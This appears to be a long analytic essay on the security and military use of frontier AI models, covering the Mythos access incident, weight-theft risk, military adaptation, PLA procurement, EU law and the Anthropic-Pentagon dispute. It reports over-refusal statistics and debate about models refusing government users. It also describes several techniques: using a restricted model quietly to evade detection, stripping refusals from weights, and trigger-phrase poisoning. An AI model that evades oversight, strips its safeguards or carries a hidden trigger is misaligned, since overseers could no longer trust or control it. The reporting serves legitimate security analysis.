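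Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors helped a group of users gain unauthorized access to the company's AI model Mythos, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group also guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that theft to a compromised open-source tool that Mercor used. Knowing a model's location is not normally enough to use it, so the contractor's access probably mattered more.

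The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks, such as making websites, and not for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware says this was meant to keep Anthropic from noticing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group described its motive as curiosity, and both explanations could be true.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Its statement did not confirm the contractor's role or the guessed address.

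None of these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The group was using the model without having a copy of it, so Anthropic or the vendor could cut off the group's access by closing the route it used. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if members of an online forum could gain access, China already had. He offered no evidence for this. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

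### Contractors inside military systems

Nobody outside a classified network could have reached a model on it by guessing an address. Contractors are already inside, because integrators and cloud hosts employ people who need extensive access to keep systems working. If one of those people let a colleague use Claude without permission, Anthropic might never find out, because it cannot read the Defense Department's prompts. The government or its contractors would have to notice the unusual use.

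The Pentagon has not always known who works on its computer systems. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Because the Pentagon restricts who may handle such data, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers and entered their commands for them. The escorts often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful, and some were former soldiers with little coding experience.

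Microsoft had worked this way for about a decade, through three administrations, without Pentagon officials noticing. The company said it had told the government about the arrangement. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, and in it the company did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work soon after the first report. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems, and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Microsoft had used similar escorts in its cloud service for civilian agencies. It declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other countries would take over the Pentagon work.

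ProPublica exposed an opportunity for espionage, but no theft is known. The arrangement ended months before GenAI.mil brought frontier models to Level 5 systems, so it is not evidence that anyone in China could reach a model's weights. It does show that a military buyer can go ten years without knowing who maintains its computers. An engineer with enough access to repair a server may also be able to copy what is on it, including a model.

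### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers and off staff laptops |
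| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The study identified 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover. It warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, an attacker may be able to steal a less secure spare copy of the weights even if the main copy is well protected. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

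The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, not on attempts to break into real systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Two years later, the leading developers appear to be at around SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary. That estimate fits what Anthropic has promised. Its ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and broad state hacking campaigns, but not states that develop new attacks for a particular target. Some practice may have been worse. In a talk called *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the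 draft standard, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues wrote that the gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it was still widening, and that developers face threats from states that no single company can deal with alone. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

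Even SL5 for weights would leave other valuable things exposed, including the know-how behind models. This know-how is harder to contain than weights, because an engineer can pass some of it on in a short conversation. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate set of five security levels for protecting it.

No public assessment seems to place the Pentagon's classified networks on RAND's scale. The Pentagon's Impact Levels do not measure resistance to attackers, so an Impact Level 6 network is not automatically above SL5. Among many other measures, SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top secret information, a grade above the secret data on Level 6. Thiergart and colleagues plan to work out in a later draft how Level 6 requirements correspond to SL5.

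The operators of a classified network probably vet staff and keep outsiders away better than a commercial developer does. But the developer normally keeps its own copy of the model, and a foreign intelligence service can target whichever copy is easier to steal.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that *n* organisations hold a model's weights and that each has a probability *p* of having them stolen in a given year. The probability that none of them suffers a theft that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

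If eight organisations hold the same model and each has an independent 2% chance of losing it to theft in a given year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15% a year. Over five years it rises to about 55%. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate the chance of theft from each holder, and the eight companies that the Pentagon listed for its classified networks do not all hold the same model. If each of the eight held a different model, 15% would be the yearly chance that at least one of the eight models was stolen.

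The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, which is unlikely. Holders share cloud providers, software and contractors, so a single flaw could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case where all eight always failed together, the chance of a theft would be 2% a year, not 15%. But a thief who steals from one company may also learn how to get into another, as the information stolen from Mercor shows.

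Holders also differ in how secure they are. If one of the eight had a 10% chance of losing the weights and the other seven stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one loss would be about 22%. Taking the model away from that holder would lower it to 13%.

The risk of stolen access depends more on the number of people who can use a model than on the number of organisations. If 5,000 people could use a restricted model and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one outsider getting in that year would be about 39%. Few of those people would normally be able to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless developers reduced the number of people who could access them to the low tens.

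## Civilian models put to military use, and military systems put to civilian use

An army can usually get a commercial AI model without stealing it, by paying for access or by downloading the weights if the developer has published them. But the public version may contain little information about the army's work, have no link to its data and refuse some of its requests. Armed forces and their suppliers therefore adapt it, sometimes for uses far from its original purpose, such as choosing targets. Civilian agencies also repurpose military systems, as when a police force takes over one built for war.

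### Turning a general model into a military one

Developers train commercial models on plenty of public text about war, but not on an army's own forms, jargon and procedures. *SALUTE* (2026) describes a three-stage way of filling this gap:

- In continual pretraining, the model goes on learning to predict text, as it did in its original training, but the text is now about defence. This adds knowledge.
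- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The researchers made theirs from military doctrine and ten years of defence news.
- In preference alignment, the model learns to favour the kind of answer that people or other models have rated more highly.

The US company EdgeRunner AI built one of its military models on gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, and another on a model from the French developer Mistral.

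Connecting a model to military software can change its use just as much without altering the weights. An integrator's program searches a database for relevant reports, adds them to the user's question and sends everything to the model. It then shows the answer to an analyst or passes it to another program. A model that summarises customer complaints can summarise intercepted phone calls in the same way. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) observes that armed forces increasingly build commercial language models into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting.

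The developers help adapt their models to military use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The four agreements of July 2025 let the Pentagon give Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models, take part in simulated crises and forecast risks. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later amendment lets OpenAI post its engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

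This is much closer cooperation than selling software. But the government blacked out large parts of the documents, and permission to share data does not show what the Pentagon actually shared. It is unclear whether any of the four companies trained a model on military data under these agreements, or whether such training affected a publicly available model.

### Government versions that refuse less

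Public models refuse some requests that soldiers may have lawful reasons to make. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank targets for drone strikes. A military buyer may want to remove that refusal, but "fewer refusals" can also mean a much milder change.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This could simply mean that Claude Gov will summarise a document marked secret, which a public model might treat as leaked. Anthropic also says it put the models through the same safety testing as its others. It gives no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was.

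Other developers seem to have gone further. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their models' ordinary safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. It did not specify which safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI said it would not give the department "guardrails off" models for classified work, and that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different networks. In April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, a term The Information had first reported.

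The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the files marked the document as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the signed version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon has not released the final text, and it blacked out the corresponding passage in the contract for classified networks. The document is therefore good evidence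 of the terms the Pentagon sought, but not of the final terms.

### How often military models refuse

The most detailed public measurements of refusals come from EdgeRunner. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) reports tests of 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. A second model sorted the responses.

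| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |

The remaining responses were evasive, blank or admitted a lack of information.

The last two rows are the most informative, because EdgeRunner 20B is a military version of gpt-oss-20b. Its military training changed how often it refused by less than one question in 221. Evidently, teaching a model more about a subject does not by itself remove its refusals. EdgeRunner Medium refused far less, but FitzGerald and colleagues did not report a score for the Mistral model it is based on, so it is unclear whether the military training was the reason.

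The company then altered EdgeRunner 20B to make it refuse less. Refusals fell from 96.7% to 29.0%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. Getting it to answer 93% of the questions lowered those scores by 14%. So someone who holds the weights can remove most of the refusals with little loss of accuracy, but removing nearly all of them makes the model noticeably worse.

EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits from evidence that general ones refuse too much. The veterans chose questions likely to draw refusals, so a 97% refusal rate on their test does not mean that models would refuse soldiers 97% of the time. The test used the public versions of the commercial models, not the ones supplied to the Pentagon.

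In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Refusals were rare, almost the opposite of EdgeRunner's result. DeepSeek R1, which refused least often in EdgeRunner's test, was one of the less stable models here, with refusals in nine of the 12 categories. Johns and colleagues had screened out violent content and mostly asked which rule applied, whereas EdgeRunner tested requests for help, so a refusal rate means little unless one knows what the models were asked.

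Accuracy in the exam ranged from 81% to 95%. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. A confident wrong answer about detainees could lead to a crime, while a soldier who gets a refusal at least knows to ask someone else. An army ought to want models to keep refusing clearly unlawful orders, but neither test measured how often they do.

### Personal data and targeting

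Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models can spread military capability even if nobody adapts them for an army. At the time, US policy focused mainly on models that might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that almost no model had reached. But armed forces were already using AI to watch people and find targets.

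Khlaaf and colleagues begin their argument with training data. Developers collect text and images from the web, and some buy data from brokers, so the training data includes a great deal of personal information. Details such as where people live, what they do and whom they know can help intelligence services as well as advertisers. Foreign governments can use a commercial model trained on this information, and may be able to recover some of it by asking the model questions, so keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect it. The researchers add that developers have no reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model, and that some attempts to do so make the data easier to reconstruct.

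They also worry that an enemy could sabotage a model's training. Armed forces normally want to trace every part of a critical system to its source, but nobody can do this for a model trained on billions of web pages and corrected by large numbers of contract workers. An enemy could plant misleading pages where developers are likely to collect them, or recruit someone who rates the model's answers. The model might then behave normally until a particular phrase made it fail.

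The worry about sabotage seems stronger than the one about personal data. One of the main examples given for the worry about personal data is Lavender, an Israeli system that used such data to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. It shows how dangerous personal data can be in targeting, but, as those who cite it acknowledge, Lavender is not a general-purpose model. In another example, someone connected smart glasses to a face-search service and had a language model work out strangers' names and jobs. The model got those details from web pages that the face search had found, not from its own training data.

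A general model is probably more useful to an intelligence service for analysing records the service supplies than for retrieving personal data from the model's training. If so, removing personal data from training sets would protect people's privacy but do much less to stop surveillance. A service with a million stolen phone records could still analyse them using a model trained without personal data.

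### Would separate military models be better?

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments may need to keep military AI separate from commercial models, and propose studying whether armed forces could build their own models without commercial components. They acknowledge that these models would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe the models' answers might still extract information from them.

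A separate military model would probably be weaker and more expensive. Commercial developers can spread the cost of training over many customers, and classified archives are too small and specialised to train a model on everything it needs, from grammar to chemistry. A military developer would still want a huge amount of public text, which would again include personal data unless someone filtered it out. The developer could at least record where each part came from. But it would struggle to improve its models as quickly as commercial developers do, and an army with only one model of its own would again depend on a single supplier.

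Even EdgeRunner, which wants military models designed "from the ground up", does not propose full separation from civilian models. FitzGerald and colleagues call for replacing the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse, but not the first and most expensive stage. Replacing the later stages would remove unwanted refusals but could leave any sabotaged data from the first stage in place.

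The objection about cost is much weaker for models with one narrow job. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, on modest computers. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. An army can afford to build narrow models like these itself and record where every image came from.

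These examples also count against the focus on commercial chatbots. A model doesn't need to contain personal information to recognise a destroyer's radar. It would make sense to start separation with weapons that recognise targets, where it costs little and mistakes can kill people. Replacing commercial models for drafting and translation would cost an army a great deal and bring less benefit.

Developers already offer partial separation. Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to customers in classified environments, so a foreign government cannot open an account and query it. This protects what the model has learned about military work, but it does not solve the problem of tracing the data, because Claude Gov comes from the same developer as the public models and presumably shares much of their training.

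### China's use of open-weight models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool called ChatBIT from a version of Meta's Llama and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

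*Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 assessment by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that Chinese military intelligence tools very likely used foreign models, including Meta's, as well as Chinese ones. It also described a state-owned defence institute's patent application for a model trained on intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from human sources, though the institute may never have built the model. Some Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on answers from closed American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

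DeepSeek became the PLA's most visible choice of AI model in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months. A Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

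Two committees of the US House of Representatives published further records in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency's account of their report, describes three purchases that the PLA wanted to make:

- In October 2024 it wanted GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on a military office network, where staff could adapt the models.
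- In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.
- A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a March 2025 notice that contains the same two phrases. In it, a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models. The two notices may concern the same project, so counting them as two purchases without checking would be a mistake.

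The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. They did not publish what the visitors discussed, and may not have known.

Procurement notices are fairly good evidence of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) used thousands of notices from 2023 and 2024 to study the PLA's priorities. The notices are poorer evidence of what the PLA uses, since a supplier may deliver late, deliver something that does not work, or never win a contract. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the most sensitive purchases probably never appear on a public website, so the notices may also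 leave out the most important uses.

In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid American carriers to remove. They want the US to produce its own competitive open-weight models. Such models might win customers from DeepSeek, but China's armed forces could also download them.

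### When the police take over an exempt system

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the supplier is a ministry or a private company. The Act does cover a system if its supplier also sells it for civilian purposes.

A military system that watches drone video and flags people who behave suspiciously does not have to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. If the army lends it to the police for a weekend to watch a football crowd, the military exemption no longer covers that use. The legal researcher Emanuele Gambula, quoted in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), says that the Act applies even if the civilian use is brief.

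The Act's preamble makes the new user responsible for making the system comply with the law. The requirements depend on how the system is used. The Act bans some practices, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious threats and missing people. It classes many other police systems as high-risk. For these, someone must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

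The law covers the transfer, but the police may have no way to comply. They cannot check whether the training data represent a European city if the data are classified or come from a battlefield. They also may not know what the developers told the system to treat as suspicious. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that checks at this stage come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how people collected the data and trained the model.

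Gambula replied that military systems do have to meet procurement and certification standards. These could show that the drone system works in bad weather and resists jamming. They would be less likely to show how often it mistakes a fan running to catch a bus for an attacker, or whether it makes this mistake more often with some ethnic groups than others.

Governments also have two ways to loosen the rules. In an urgent case, police can start using a high-risk system before its assessment, provided they request authorisation without undue delay. A government may also argue that an operation concerns national security, which would keep the system outside the Act. A counter-terrorism unit could make that argument more easily than officers at a football match, but many cases fall in between.

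It is hard to tell how often such transfers happen. The EU funds military AI through its European Defence Fund, including €18 million for a project on systems that can learn from little data, but no single EU institution tracks what happens to the results. Besliu mainly describes companies that sell to both military and civilian customers, such as Indra, a Spanish company that leads a fund project on military cyber defence and offers a platform for both defence and civilian infrastructure. This shows that companies have the opportunity and motive to move technology between the two markets, but not that a European police force has taken over an exempt system.

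### From Iraq to Baltimore

A clear case of transfer comes from the US. In the 2000s Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, led development of a camera system that could film a whole town from an aircraft. American forces used it in Iraq against people who planted roadside bombs. After an explosion, analysts could play the recording backwards to see who had been at the spot and where they had come from.

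McNutt left the Air Force and founded a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to offer the same method to police. The company flew aircraft over Baltimore in 2016 without the public's knowledge, until *Bloomberg Businessweek* revealed the trial. The city ran another trial, this time openly, from May to October 2020. On a typical day, aircraft filmed about 90% of Baltimore for some 12 hours. Each person appeared as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a house and use cameras on the ground to help identify the person.

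In June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, because it let police reconstruct people's movements over many days without a warrant. The city had ended the programme by then.

The army used the camera to look for bombers during the war in Iraq. Police in Baltimore used it to record around half a million residents, nearly all of them unconnected to any crime. The camera did much the same job in both places, but the people under it had different rights, so a technical test in Iraq could not have settled whether its use in Baltimore was lawful.

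People, rather than AI, did the tracking in Baltimore, and they could follow only a limited number of dots. Software that followed every dot automatically would remove this limit, and a police force that bought it would only have to decide whose movements to look up.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Pentagon sometimes gives its technology to the public on purpose. From 2023 to 2025, its research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Teams had to publish their systems' code to be eligible for the main prizes. The release was deliberate and civilian use was the aim from the start, so this was neither a leak nor repurposing.

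The organisers hid flaws in copies of real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The competing systems generally combined language models with fuzzing, a technique that sends a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can suggest where to look, write inputs that reach that part of the code and draft a repair. The systems could prove a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it. A good repair had to stop that input from triggering the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

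Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Together their systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than an expert would charge for several days' work. Team Atlanta, made up of researchers from American and South Korean universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize. Four of the seven teams released their systems the day DARPA announced the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow.

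DARPA had good reasons to publish the systems. Hospitals, water companies and the armed forces all depend on open-source programs, many of which are maintained by volunteers with little money. A secret system could have protected the Pentagon's own networks, but the volunteers could not have run it themselves. DARPA and its partner agency for health research also offered the teams another $1.4 million to help add the technology to software that critical infrastructure uses.

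The risk is that attackers can download the same code and use only the part that finds flaws, which the systems did better than repairing them. An attacker could have tried to exploit all 54 planted flaws that the systems found, including the 11 they failed to repair. Even a successful repair protects only the people who install it, as with Apple's repairs for Coruna.

An attacker who finds an input that crashes a program usually still has to do much more work to turn it into an exploit that gives control of someone's computer. The published systems also relied on commercial language models, whose developers can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. This safeguard is limited, because the code is public and a skilled user could connect it to an open-weight model.

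Anthropic made the opposite choice when it restricted Mythos, which gave defenders a head start. A head start is worth more when a tool is much better than anything attackers already have. DARPA would have gained less by holding its systems back, because fuzzing programs had been free for years and the teams had built on widely available models. Holding the systems back would also have kept them from the volunteers DARPA most wanted to help. Publishing them was probably right, but the same reasoning would not justify publishing the weights of a model like Mythos.

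## Misuse by authorised users and the dispute over contract limits

Keeping outsiders out of a system does not stop misuse by people with authorised access. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately abused the agency's surveillance powers. Several had spied on current or former partners. One man had listened to calls on nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women, and the agency found out only because a woman he was seeing became suspicious.

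Nobody defended these searches, which invaded people's privacy and broke the agency's own rules. Disagreement starts when the organisation itself wants to do something that its supplier considers harmful and the law does not clearly forbid.

### Three tests for one search

Data brokers sell location records from phone apps to American agencies, among other buyers. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data, some of it from Americans' phones, and that it did not think it needed a warrant. It said its staff had searched the American records five times in two and a half years.

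A human analyst can only get through so many records. An AI agent could go through millions of them, work out who lives where and write a profile of each person. Suppose a Pentagon analyst with valid access asks a model to do this for every phone that was near a political protest. There are three ways to judge whether this is misuse:

- **Harm.** People may stay away from protests if they expect the armed forces to profile them, and the model will sometimes link a phone to the wrong person. A defender of the search would answer that it might reveal someone planning an attack, and that any advertiser could have bought the same data.
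- **Law.** In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Singling people out for their politics could still violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly. A court might therefore find the purchase lawful and this particular search unlawful.
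- **The supplier's terms.** The search would break a contract that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. A contract that allows every lawful use would rule it out only if the law did.

A user can break a supplier's terms without misusing the system. An analyst who writes a retirement speech with a model licensed for logistics has breached the contract but harmed nobody. But a supplier may write its terms to prevent harms that the law does not cover, which raises the question of whether the supplier or the government should decide what is harmful. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in dispute over this since late 2025.

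### From negotiation to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits do not seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. With them in place, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

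The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. In months of emails with Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance laws with AI in mind.

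On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly involved Claude. The Pentagon says that an Anthropic executive later questioned this use in a conversation with a contractor. Axios reported that Anthropic denies raising concerns about the operation. Neither side disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department the company had no objection. On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

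Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Another Anthropic executive at the meeting, whose account the government did not dispute, said Hegseth told them that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needs it.

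Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

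Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received it the next day, and that day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." That week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

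| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
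| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The courts had already disagreed in the spring. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the appeals judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The US had begun bombing Iran the day after Hegseth announced the designation.

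In her final ruling, in August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given the company the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, not a company's open refusal to accept contract terms. The government's evidence was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their case depended on whether the department could trust Anthropic.

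The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" as refusing to allow something. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog's summary of the opinion, quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

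Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should mean something similarly hostile and deceptive. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The difference between the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and "any person" covers more people than "an adversary". But the majority's definition of "manipulate" seems too broad, because an ordinary software licence that limits the number of users also controls a product and rules out some uses of it. The law offers other protection by requiring the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. That protection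 is weak if judges defer heavily to the Secretary on both points.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about free speech, and the different wording cannot explain why. Lin looked at Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and found retaliation. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Michael's memorandum supports both readings, because he complains about the restrictions but also counts Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as part of the risk.

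The courts also weighed the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model and that the department tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the department will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them. Testers would probably notice if a model refused to help plan air strikes, but they could easily miss one that failed only in rare circumstances. The remaining risk justifies testing every supplier's models, but it does little to justify excluding only one supplier.

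On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former officials, including a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief in support. Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) that they called the security rationale a pretext because the department announced the penalty before producing any formal justification.

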